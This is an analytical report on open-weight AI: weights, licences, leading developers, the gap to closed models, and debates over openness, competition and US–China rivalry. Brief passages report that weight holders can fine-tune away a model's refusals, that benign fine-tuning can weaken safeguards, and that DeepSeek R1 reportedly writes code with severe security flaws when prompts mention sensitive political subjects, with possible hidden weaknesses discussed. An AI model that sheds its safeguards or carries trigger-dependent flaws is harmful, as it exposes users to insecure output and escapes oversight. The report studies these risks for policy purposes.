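# Open-source AI: access, competition and the effects of racing

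## What open models are and who releases them

Open-source AI, in the everyday sense, is artificial intelligence that a developer publishes for anyone to download, run and change. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead keep their strongest models on their own computers and sell access to them. Other developers, mostly Chinese but lately including some American firms, give away models that come within months of matching those. Supporters argue that free models spread AI more widely and stop a few firms from controlling it. Critics answer that nobody can take back a dangerous model after its release. The dispute has sharpened because companies and governments now describe AI as a race, and their rivalry gives some developers a reason to publish models and others a reason to stop.

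### Weights, and what a download allows

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model produces useful output. One DeepSeek model with 304 billion parameters takes up 167 gigabytes (Willison, 2026), small enough to fit on an ordinary laptop's disk.

A closed model's weights stay with its developer. Users send requests to the developer's service, so the developer can see the requests, refuse some of them, change the price or withdraw the model. An open-weight model's weights can be downloaded and run by anyone, though developers usually don't release the training data or code. Downloading the weights gives the user control over the model. A hospital, for example, can run it on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone else. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* points out that the hospital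 also avoids limits on the number of requests and sudden price changes. The article was published in June 2026, a day after Anthropic retired two Claude models from its service and forced every application that relied on them to switch.

People who download a model's weights can also change them. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on new examples, and AI Central describes methods that adapt a general model to a special task in hours on one high-end chip. Some developers of closed models also sell fine-tuning, but they decide how far it can go. Researchers who have the weights can examine a model's internal workings and test it for flaws without asking permission.

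Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who holds the weights can also train the refusals away, and no provider monitors what they do with the model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) stress in the *International AI Safety Report* that release is irreversible. A website can delete its own copy but not the copies people have already saved, and a developer cannot force anyone to install a corrected version. They describe one way to judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. They warn that small increases in risk can add up to a large total over many releases.

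People can have a model's weights without being able to run it. The weights of Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, fill about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, lists 64 or more specialised chips for serving it. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's conclusion that most people who have the weights of such a model cannot run it. They rent access from a hosting company instead. They lose some privacy by renting, but they can choose between hosts, which users of closed models often cannot do.

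### From closed service to open source

Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading public model, is a current example of a closed model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's successor to Kimi K3, is open-weight. OLMo, from the American research institute Ai2, is fully open-source, because Ai2 publishes the training data, training code and evaluation methods along with the weights. Bengio and colleagues divide the range from closed to open more finely, into seven levels. At the lowest level, outsiders cannot use the model at all. Near the top, developers publish weights, data and code but still restrict how people may use them.

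The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. It requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share a system. So that they can study and modify it, the developer must release the weights, the code for processing data and for training and running the model, and enough detail about the training data for others to understand and re-create it. The developer doesn't have to release the data itself, since some of it may be private. Many people use "open source" more loosely, for any model that can be downloaded.

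Even that compromise excludes most "open" models. Mozilla's September 2026 survey examined 16 notable open releases, and none came with the account of the training data that the definition requires. Users can change these models' behaviour but cannot find out what went into them, check them for copyrighted material or rebuild them from scratch. Nvidia comes closer than most large developers with its Nemotron models, publishing more about its methods and data than its Chinese competitors do. Restrictive licences are another obstacle. Meta described its Llama models as open source, but their licence forbade certain uses.

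### Repositories, licences, derivatives and distillation

Developers usually publish weights on a model repository, a public site that stores models, data and code for others to download and adapt. Hugging Face, the largest, can remove models that break its rules, but removal stops casual users more reliably than determined ones.

A licence sets the legal terms of use. The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences, long used for software, allow almost anything, including commercial use. Other licences are narrower, and one company may use both kinds. Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of its Qwen 3.8 model under Apache but restricted commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), a Japanese summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. Amazon's licence for its new Ergo model lets people run, modify, redistribute and sell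 it if they follow Amazon's acceptable use policy, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. Lawyers disagree on whether copyright covers weights, so it is uncertain whether some of these terms can be enforced.

A derivative model is an adapted version of a published model. Bengio and colleagues mention versions for minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes. Alibaba's Qwen is the most popular base for derivatives, according to the software newsletter Technically.

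Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Unlike making a derivative, it does not require the original's weights, so a developer can copy some of a closed model's abilities by sending it many questions. Many observers believe that Chinese developers have made much of their progress this way, though several of those companies deny it. Because it is unclear whether distillation infringes copyright, closed developers complain that it breaches their terms of service.

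### Who releases the strongest open models

In November 2026 the strongest open-weight models were mostly Chinese. The table's figures come from *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a running comparison of open-weight models by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Each model's score combines its results on nine tests of coding, office work, science and reasoning.

| Developer | Country | Model | Parameters | Score |
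|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 46 |
| Tencent | China | Hy4 | 774 billion | 35 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 33 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 32 |
| Thinking Machines | US | Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | 31 |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 4 | 1.1 trillion | 26 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 20 |
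| Nvidia | US | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 120 billion | 14 |

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the same index that month. The Qwen model looks weaker than Kimi, but it has about a hundredth of the parameters, so far more people have the hardware to run it.

Amazon's Ergo was released on 1 December, too late for the table, and took the lead among American open models. Amazon (2026) said it published the weights because customers wanted to run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data. According to RedMonk, Nvidia gives models away to sell more chips, and Alibaba uses them to bring customers to its cloud service. Start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have no comparable business to pay for the work, and RedMonk considers their finances the most precarious. It also reports that the Chinese state supports several of the developers in the table as part of its plan to lead the world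 in AI by 2030.

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 made people take these models more seriously. Moonshot announced the model in the middle of the month and promised the weights by 27 July. It admitted in its launch post that K3 trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall (Dubach, 2026, *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*), but K3 came third on Artificial Analysis's main index. Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter, called it "clearly the strongest open model ever released" and credited Moonshot with matching far richer companies through competent work on known methods. In late July the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese firms were distilling American models, and hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models.

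### How far open models trail closed ones

The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given time. People usually measure how far a model lies behind it by how long ago a closed model first did as well. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) did this using a version of Artificial Analysis's scores that can be compared across years. For each open model, Raschka counted forward from the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score.

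On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Ergo was 177 days behind. The count rises by a day each day until a better open model appears, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The gap also varied among earlier releases. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on its release in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

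Other methods give roughly similar answers. Mozilla arrived at 4.4 months in September, starting from the work of the nonprofit METR. METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take humans. The research group Epoch AI has put the average at three to four months, using its own index of capabilities.

Three months may be a low estimate. Raschka compares only public models, and closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The gap also depends on the test. In Amazon's figures for Ergo's rivals, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on DeepSWE, a widely used coding test, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. On a private set of tasks that Amazon draws from its own businesses and keeps out of training, Kimi scored 58.6 and Opus 5.5 scored 85.3. Amazon has an interest in how its rivals look, but its own model also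 scored 20 points below Opus on the private test, so the results are hard to dismiss as advertising.

The gap is also wider for people who run a model themselves. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that tighter American chip controls and better defences against distillation could increase Chinese models' lag to nine months.

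### Rivalry and its vocabulary

Suppose two pizza shops serve one town and each promises to deliver faster than the other. The local paper announces a "pizza war" that only one shop can survive. This is race framing, which means describing an activity as a contest that one side must win. Each owner then tells the riders to hurry through junctions, although both would choose a slower pace if the other did the same. This is racing. In AI, it means developing faster, or with less care, than a company would if its rivals were not doing the same. When a hurrying rider knocks down a pedestrian, the pedestrian is harmed and neither shop is. Economists call this a negative externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one who acts.

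An AI company is racing if it cuts short its safety tests to launch before a competitor. If the model then helps a criminal, the harm to the victim is an externality. News coverage can use race framing even when the companies it describes aren't cutting corners. The headline of Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) uses this framing by describing the decision to give away software as an act of war.

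### Four positions

Some supporters of open models argue that they speed up diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use by people, firms and countries, and keep a few companies from dictating how it is used. Others, more concerned with national interest, value open models because a country gains influence when the rest of the world builds on its technology. Critics argue that describing AI development as a race persuades companies and governments to take risks they would otherwise avoid. People who worry most about misuse accept open release for most models but would stop it for those with sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

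They disagree partly about facts: whether open models widen use and lower prices, whether sharing and rivalry speed up research, whether publication eases or intensifies the race, whether it helps attackers more than defenders, and whether rivalry is now leading developers to stop releasing models openly.

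## The view that openness spreads AI and keeps it competitive

The Open Source Initiative, Mozilla, Hugging Face and many academic researchers favour open release whichever company or country is ahead in AI. They worry most about who controls the technology. Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, fears that AI will stay in the hands of "a small number of actors". In *Mozilla President* (Surman, 2026), he called on Canada, the European Union and other middle powers to build an open alternative.

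### What adopters gain

The argument starts with the cost of training. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, estimates that a new frontier model costs the largest private developers billions of dollars in full. A start-up or university that downloads an open-weight model pays none of that. It needs only the computers to run the model, or the money to rent them.

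Competition between hosts should keep the price of using an open-weight model low. Any company with enough chips can serve such a model if the licence allows it. Hosts that serve the same weights sell nearly the same product, so they have to compete on price, speed and reliability. Only the developer and its chosen partners can sell a closed model, so a customer who dislikes the price has to change models. Licences that restrict commercial use weaken the competition between hosts.

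Adopters can also adapt a model to needs that its developer would not serve, such as minority languages. Some need to run the model on the device itself. A rescue drone, for example, cannot wait for a response from a distant data centre. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that a local model keeps working when the connection fails.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws, points out that adopters of open-weight models avoid service fees but have to spend money on computing, engineering, maintenance and testing. A cheap model that raises many false alarms can cost more overall than an expensive one, because people have to check the alarms.

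Outsiders can check a developer's claims about an open-weight model because they can inspect it without permission. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) note in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that outside auditors of closed models often cannot confirm which version they are testing, and that the developer may watch their tests or end their access. A downloaded copy stays the same until its owner changes it. Open-weight developers also disclose more on average, especially about how they build their models, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). This is a correlation in a 2024 survey of developers, and publishing weights does not require developers to explain them.

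### Lock-in

Lock-in means that switching suppliers would cost customers so much that they stay even when the price rises or the service gets worse. The Open Source Initiative argues in *Openness Made All of This Possible* that people who run an open model can avoid lock-in because they can keep one version as long as they like and run it offline.

The best example so far came on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by switching off both models for all its customers. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government lifted the restriction on Fable 5 after 18 days. Nobody could have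 switched off an open-weight model this way. But a government can still forbid people in its own country to use one, and a month later officials in Washington were considering such a ban on Chinese models. Open weights therefore protect users better from a supplier or a foreign government than from the law in their own country.

Customers can become dependent on an open model too. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model with a developer, a company that builds an application on the developer's AI, and a rival developer that arrives later. By running the application, the company learns how one family of AI models behaves and how best to instruct and test it. Much of this knowledge is useless with another family, so a company that switches has to learn again. Published weights and tools make switching easier, because the company can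 reuse some of them with the rival's model. A developer therefore has a reason to publish less when publishing would help customers leave.

Xu and colleagues also found that a law requiring full openness can backfire. A developer that expects to keep a customer may charge little at first so the customer gains experience with its models. If the law makes the customer likely to leave anyway, the developer loses its reason to charge little and raises the price at once. Companies may then do less with the model than before the law. The problem can disappear when experience carries over from one family of models to another. Xu and colleagues worked from assumptions, not market data, so nobody knows how common the problem would be.

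### Concentrated control as a risk

Konwinski shares the worry that AI could be used for cyberattacks and biological weapons, but opposes the common proposal to restrict access to it, because that would leave a few private companies to decide who may work at the frontier and which lines of research they may follow. Konwinski cites an Anthropic policy that let the company's service quietly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training rival systems. Researchers complained that the company had not told users, and Anthropic reversed the policy. Konwinski was troubled instead by the company's assumption that the decision was its to make.

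The case for openness is partly about safety. Konwinski writes that medicine and aviation became safer because capable people could openly challenge mistakes, and that they cannot do the same for AI if a handful of companies keep the strongest systems to themselves. Brookings also warns of regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to keep newcomers out.

Neither point shows that publishing weights spreads power. In *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), the Open Source Initiative reports that about 200 models, or 0.01% of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly half of all downloads. Their developers' choices about data and training affect millions of users. Those users can still change a model or leave it, which is more than a closed developer allows, but few of them could make a replacement. Konwinski accepts this and wants a shared research effort with access to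 frontier-scale computing, but concedes that it would not match the budgets of the largest companies.

### The letter of July 2026

The announcement of Kimi K3 led the Trump administration to consider restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. On 23 July 2026, nearly 200 start-ups asked the White House not to restrict them, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*. Supporters of openness made their most prominent appeal the next day, in a letter that Microsoft organised and 25 companies and organisations signed. The letter, which Nvidia published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), does not mention China.

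The signatories argue that America will lead in AI if factories, hospitals, farms and schools use it, regardless of who owns the best model. They think open weights would help because organisations could use small specialised models for most tasks and pay frontier prices only for the hardest ones. They expect competition to spread from models to chips, cloud services and applications, and customers to keep their own data and the expertise they build.

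They go further on safety than most companies had before. They argue that closed models can fail, or attackers can break into them, without outsiders noticing, and that depending on a few such models creates "single points of failure". Letting many people test a model is, they suggest, one of the most important ways to make AI safe. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control of them and nobody can easily trace or reverse modified versions. But they say attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar strength.

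They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation as an ordinary technique. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, called this defence the one surprising note. They want narrower legal measures against unlawful copying from closed models, but they do not say how to tell such copying from ordinary distillation. The letter contains no figures and cites no research.

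### Who signed, and what they sell

The first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation, and the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Those two firms had founded another signatory, a lobbying group called the American Innovators Network, as Huxiu noted in *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026). OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend. By 3 August, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 signatories, including Amazon, the chipmakers AMD and Intel, and CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI. Anthropic is not on the list.

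Many of these companies stand to make money from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and it plans to spend $26 billion over five years on its own open-weight models, according to 吕 (2026), in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that users of open models could become Nvidia's main customers, because OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on its chips. Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out computing power, whichever model a customer runs. Replit builds its software on other companies' models and would like them to be cheap. Even Mozilla, a nonprofit, owns a company that makes open-source AI tools.

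Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) concluded that how a company makes money helps predict its position. OpenAI and Google fit this rule badly, since both mostly sell closed models. The day after the letter appeared, 吕 explained OpenAI's absence as a defence of its closed business, but OpenAI signed within days. Forlini suspects it signed because it fears a government that decides which models companies may offer. Motives are hard to infer from a list of signatories. Self-interest doesn't make the signatories wrong, but their number adds little to the evidence when so many of them would profit.

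### The analogy with open-source software

The letter begins with the programmers who started sharing their code in the 1980s, and most supporters of open models also draw a comparison with open-source software, which now runs most of the internet. The Open Source Initiative cites an estimate that companies would have to spend about 3.5 times as much on software if open-source software didn't exist. It adds that closed developers train their models with open-source tools and base them on the transformer, a design that researchers published for anyone to use. This history is accurate, but models differ from software in ways that matter to the argument.

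People can read a program's source code, so anyone who has it can find a mistake, correct it and rebuild the program. A model's weights come from training, and nobody can read them line by line. Even someone who also had the training data and code might not be able to rebuild identical weights, as *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) notes. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) therefore compares open-weight models with proprietary desktop programs, which people can run on their own computers but whose source code they cannot read. It compares only fully open models with open-source software.

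This weakens the signatories' claim that openness made software secure and will do the same for AI. Huxiu objects that the signatories have switched arguments, because trust in open software comes from being able to read it, whereas people can only test open weights. Testing is still valuable, but researchers who have only the weights cannot trace a fault to the data that caused it.

Software is also cheap to copy and run, so volunteers with ordinary computers can improve it. Tan and colleagues, who support open AI, think this is not true of large models, which take thousands of chips and weeks or months to train, and then need costly chips every day to serve users. *From OSS to Open Source AI* (Ye and Zhou, 2026) compares about 1.4 million software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with a similar number of model repositories on Hugging Face. By some measures, people interacted more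 than 100 times as much on the software projects. Among contributors to the models, 98.91% belonged to the organisation that had published them or worked for Hugging Face. Software users reported bugs and suggested features, while model users mostly discussed how to run the model and how well it performed.

These counts probably understate what people do with open models, since someone who improves a model usually publishes the result as a separate derivative. The original gains little from that work. Volunteers can take over an open-source program when its sponsor leaves, but users of an open model can only keep the version they have until somebody pays to train the next. Meta published its Llama weights through 2025, then offered its 2026 model, Muse Spark, only through its own applications and service. Tan and colleagues conclude that governments should pay for training and hosting, as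 they pay for roads and libraries.

Repairs are also harder. Neither software maintainers nor developers of open models can force anyone to install a fix, but people with faulty software usually want it fixed, while someone who has trained a model to stop refusing harmful requests wants it to stay that way. Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it on harmless data, and a flaw in a popular model passes into the derivatives built on it, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai. When the developer publishes corrected weights, the makers of those derivatives have to repeat their own adaptation to benefit.

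### Which claims need testing

Some arguments for openness don't need empirical testing. Anyone who downloads a model avoids the cost of training it and can keep using it after the developer stops supporting it. Whether a few companies should decide who may use the strongest AI is a political question that evidence can inform but not settle.

The economic and research claims can both be tested. If the economic claims are right, open models should reach people and firms that would otherwise have used less AI or none, and should lower prices more than competition among closed developers would alone. Customers should also switch between hosts and models in practice. If the research claim is right, work that needed the weights should have produced discoveries or safeguards that developers would not soon have found themselves.

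Even people who accept the other arguments for openness disagree about security. The Open Source Initiative cites research that found no evidence that open-weight models are more vulnerable to misuse than closed ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed with the signatories on access and customer control but thought broad access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders.

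## The view that open models are a means of national advantage

Other supporters of open models care most about which country makes them. They expect developers around the world to build on a handful of free models, and they think the country that supplies those models will gain influence over the developers. They conclude that a country should want the world's default open models to be its own. Politicians in both Washington and Beijing have made versions of this argument.

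### What the supplier is supposed to gain

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which signed the July letter, has argued for this position at length. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, a paper for the firm, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) expect competition to shift from building the best model to building the best platform for making other models. Open models suit that purpose because they are cheap and developers can change them freely. They argue that whoever supplies the platform can influence the technology's direction and the "incentives and norms" of the people who build on it. The United States could therefore have the strongest closed models and still lose influence, which Ramaswamy and Perault believe is already happening.

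In a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), the firm's co-founder argues that model weights carry their makers' values, and that these values will affect how billions of devices handle subjects such as Tiananmen Square. The think tank CNAS (2026) is more concerned that widespread use of Chinese systems creates dependence that the Chinese Communist Party could exploit. It argues that this use also spreads security flaws, even if officials in Beijing do nothing.

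Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues on safety grounds that the US government should make safer American open models a national priority, so that China does not supply the whole world. The argument makes sense if people will download some open model whatever governments do, because it then matters how carefully the developer trained it.

### From suspicion to support in Washington

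American officials did not always want more open models. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, several politicians proposed licensing schemes that could have stopped some releases. In 2024 a Commerce Department agency reviewed the evidence and recommended that the government monitor open models without restricting them.

DeepSeek's R1 model, published in January 2025, then moved the American government from tolerating open models to supporting them. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call", and that July his administration devoted a section of its AI Action Plan to encouraging open-source and open-weight AI. The plan made open models a strategic asset, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, an account of a study by Stanford University researchers. In August, OpenAI published its first open-weight models in almost six years.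 The Stanford researchers see this as a direct response to Chinese competition, and think that competition made Americans more willing to accept the risks of open release.

Ramaswamy and Perault want the government to go further by buying open models, publishing its own AI tools and giving researchers affordable computing. They also want officials to pursue people who misuse open models rather than blame the models. Their firm invests in start-ups that would benefit from free models and subsidised computing.

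The largest AI developers want Congress to let them cooperate against security threats, including Chinese distillation, without breaking antitrust law. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes granting this antitrust protection to any company that agrees to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

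The release schedule matters because a company that builds a product on a model wants to know that a better version will follow. American releases are voluntary and irregular, which the institute considers a main reason developers choose Chinese models. Licences also differ. Among open releases with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of the Chinese models have an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 29% of the American ones.

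The institute admits that few models would suit its plan, because a model has to be strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and different enough from the developer's commercial products that publishing it would not give away intellectual property. Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro only about three months behind the best closed models, so an American company would have to openly release something close to its current product to beat it.

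Congress has considered a simpler kind of help. H.R. 10152, which members of the House introduced on 27 August 2026, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to support the adoption and use of American open models. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026) records that the House sent the bill to its Committee on Energy and Commerce, the first stage after introduction. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported in September that Congress was advancing a bill, apparently the same one, that would also publicise the risks of using Chinese models. If the bill does not become law before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

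### The House committees and the Huawei comparison

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published *Beijing's AI Playbook*. Their committees had spent seven months examining why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. Their case studies were Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

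The chairmen compare Chinese models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned in 2012 that this equipment threatened American networks, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to provide $5 billion to "rip and replace" it. Cheap drones from another Chinese company, DJI, spread similarly among police forces, farmers and federal agencies before the government restricted new foreign drone models in December 2025.

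They think AI will be harder to remove than a radio. An inspector can find a radio on a mast, but a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into products whose buyers never learn where it came from. Anysphere built Composer 2, a model it sells under its own name, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

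The chairmen also argue that China wants this dependence. China's cabinet, the State Council, has called for open-source AI with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have written about combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". According to the chairmen, the terms are already getting worse for users. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

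They make 12 recommendations. To build an American alternative, they want the government to give developers of open-weight models public computing and shared testing facilities, and to buy the results. They would also bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and the riskiest functions in critical infrastructure. An "AI bill of materials" would list the models inside a product so buyers could trace them.

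The same plan would give American open-weight developers lawful access to frontier models for training. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, sees this as a possible framework for domestic distillation and expects lobbyists for OpenAI and Anthropic to be horrified. The chairmen want to punish Chinese companies for distilling the same models through fraudulent accounts, but they see distillation itself as something America could use.

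Uren welcomes the plan for an American alternative but finds the security warnings vague. The chairmen warn that ordinary tests may miss flaws in Chinese models, and Uren replies that this is probably true of any AI system.

### Why Chinese companies publish their models

Chinese companies had their own reasons to publish before the state took much interest. According to the Stanford research, DeepSeek apparently made its breakthrough with little direct state support. Premier Li Qiang invited its founder to a government symposium only after its V3 model succeeded.

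One reason Chinese developers released open models was a shortage of chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. Chinese developers responded with designs that need less computing, such as mixture of experts, in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. Open release also helps with the shortage, because a company that publishes its weights can leave users and hosting companies to supply their own chips, while one that sells a closed service needs chips for every customer. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* adds that open release lets Chinese models reach users abroad without an export licence.

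Chinese developers also learn from one another's releases. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, thinks this open ecosystem lets them work close to the frontier despite limited computing power, according to The News' *China’s open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*. The commission describes a "self-reinforcing competitive advantage", in which factories and logistics networks that use the models generate data for improving them. Competition then led companies that had preferred closed models to release open ones. Baidu, whose chief executive had argued against opening models, published its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025.

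The state's support became more explicit in July 2026, when Xi Jinping encouraged open source without attaching conditions. On 16 July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, where it will be based. The UN secretary-general attended. Homeland Security Newswire describes the organisation as a way to spread Chinese AI abroad, but notes that it could also ration access. Other Chinese officials were more cautious than Xi. The planning ministry tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, and the national standards body began drafting rules for how developers release and reuse open models.

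Some governments have helped fund national models built on Chinese weights. Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it launched in March 2026, received some of its funding from Geniac, the government's AI programme. People who inspected its configuration files found that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. Abeja, another Japanese developer with Geniac funding, started from Alibaba's Qwen, as did the makers of Sea-Lion, Singapore's flagship model. Neither country has a frontier developer, so without Chinese models they would have to start from a third country's model or pay to train one from scratch.

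### Whether a copy creates dependence

Beijing cannot switch off copies of a model that people have already downloaded, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Unlike network equipment, a model on a company's own servers can keep running without parts or updates from its maker.

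The committees' case studies give reasons to doubt that companies would struggle to stop using Chinese models. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one, which was embedded in a larger system, could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Anysphere told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

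Companies under investigation have a reason to make switching look easy, and these three employ far more software engineers than a rural phone carrier. Even so, six months for the hardest case is much less than the years and billions of dollars spent replacing Huawei's equipment. Airbnb's Qwen-based assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, but the company told reporters that its AI runs "overwhelmingly on US-origin models", according to *Reported US plan to expose firms using Chinese AI slammed*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

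Users depend more on future versions than on the copies they already have, because a copy of today's Kimi will still work in two years but will be far behind newer models. If Beijing stopped new releases, the harm would depend on the next best source of open models. In early December, Amazon's Ergo was 84 days further behind the closed frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so users would lose roughly three months of progress. The loss would have been larger before Amazon released Ergo, and would grow again if American companies stopped publishing their models. This is the strongest part of the dependence argument, and it supports the Manhattan Institute's emphasis on a schedule.

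Licences give a developer less power over existing users. The Apache licence is irrevocable, so Alibaba cannot withdraw permission it has already given. But it can attach stricter terms to later or larger models, as it did with the largest Qwen 3.8. A company that has built its product on Qwen may then have to accept those terms, stay with an older model or move to a competitor.

A company that has fine-tuned Qwen must repeat that work if it switches to another model, as in Xu and colleagues' account of lock-in. The Manhattan Institute counts 151,448 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, 2.6 times as many as all of Meta's models have, so many developers have done some of this work. But DoorDash's 25 model families suggest that large users don't commit to one. A habit of using Qwen also gives Alibaba an advantage over DeepSeek, as well as giving China an advantage over America.

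The Huawei comparison works better when a model comes with other Chinese products. Huawei markets DeepSeek models as part of its cloud services in Africa, according to The Decoder. A customer who takes that offer depends on Huawei's computers and its contract with Huawei, even though the weights are free elsewhere.

A model's content can influence its users even if they could easily switch to another model. The Manhattan Institute cites tests by CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, in which DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. The difference remained when testers ran downloaded copies in English. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the request mentioned politically sensitive subjects such as Tibet. The flaws could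 be an accidental result of training the model to avoid those subjects, and the institute says there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a hidden weakness in any model. Adopters who notice such behaviour can try to train it away. These tests support Horowitz's claim about values better than the case studies support the claim about leverage, but they measured only what models wrote, not whether it changed readers' minds.

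Qian complains in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many claims about Chinese advantages in AI mistake ambitions for achievements. That criticism applies to the chairmen's use of the phrase "ecosystem binding", which describes what some researchers in China hope for. DoorDash's answers are better evidence of how far those researchers have succeeded.

Open release also limits the leverage a government can gain from its country's models. Foreign developers choose open weights partly because nobody can take them away, and the order that made Anthropic suspend two models in June 2026 gave developers another reason to do so. If Beijing withheld new models to put pressure on one country, users everywhere else would have a reason to look for another supplier.

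### Where the two views part

The companies that signed the July letter also wanted America to lead, but through wide use of AI, regardless of who owned the best model. The House chairmen, by contrast, see an American company that builds on Qwen as part of the problem. People would likewise disagree about Rakuten's model. Someone who cares about access would see that Rakuten got a strong base model cheaply and can run and alter it without anyone's permission, while someone in Washington who cares about national advantage would see that a close ally has adopted a rival's technology.

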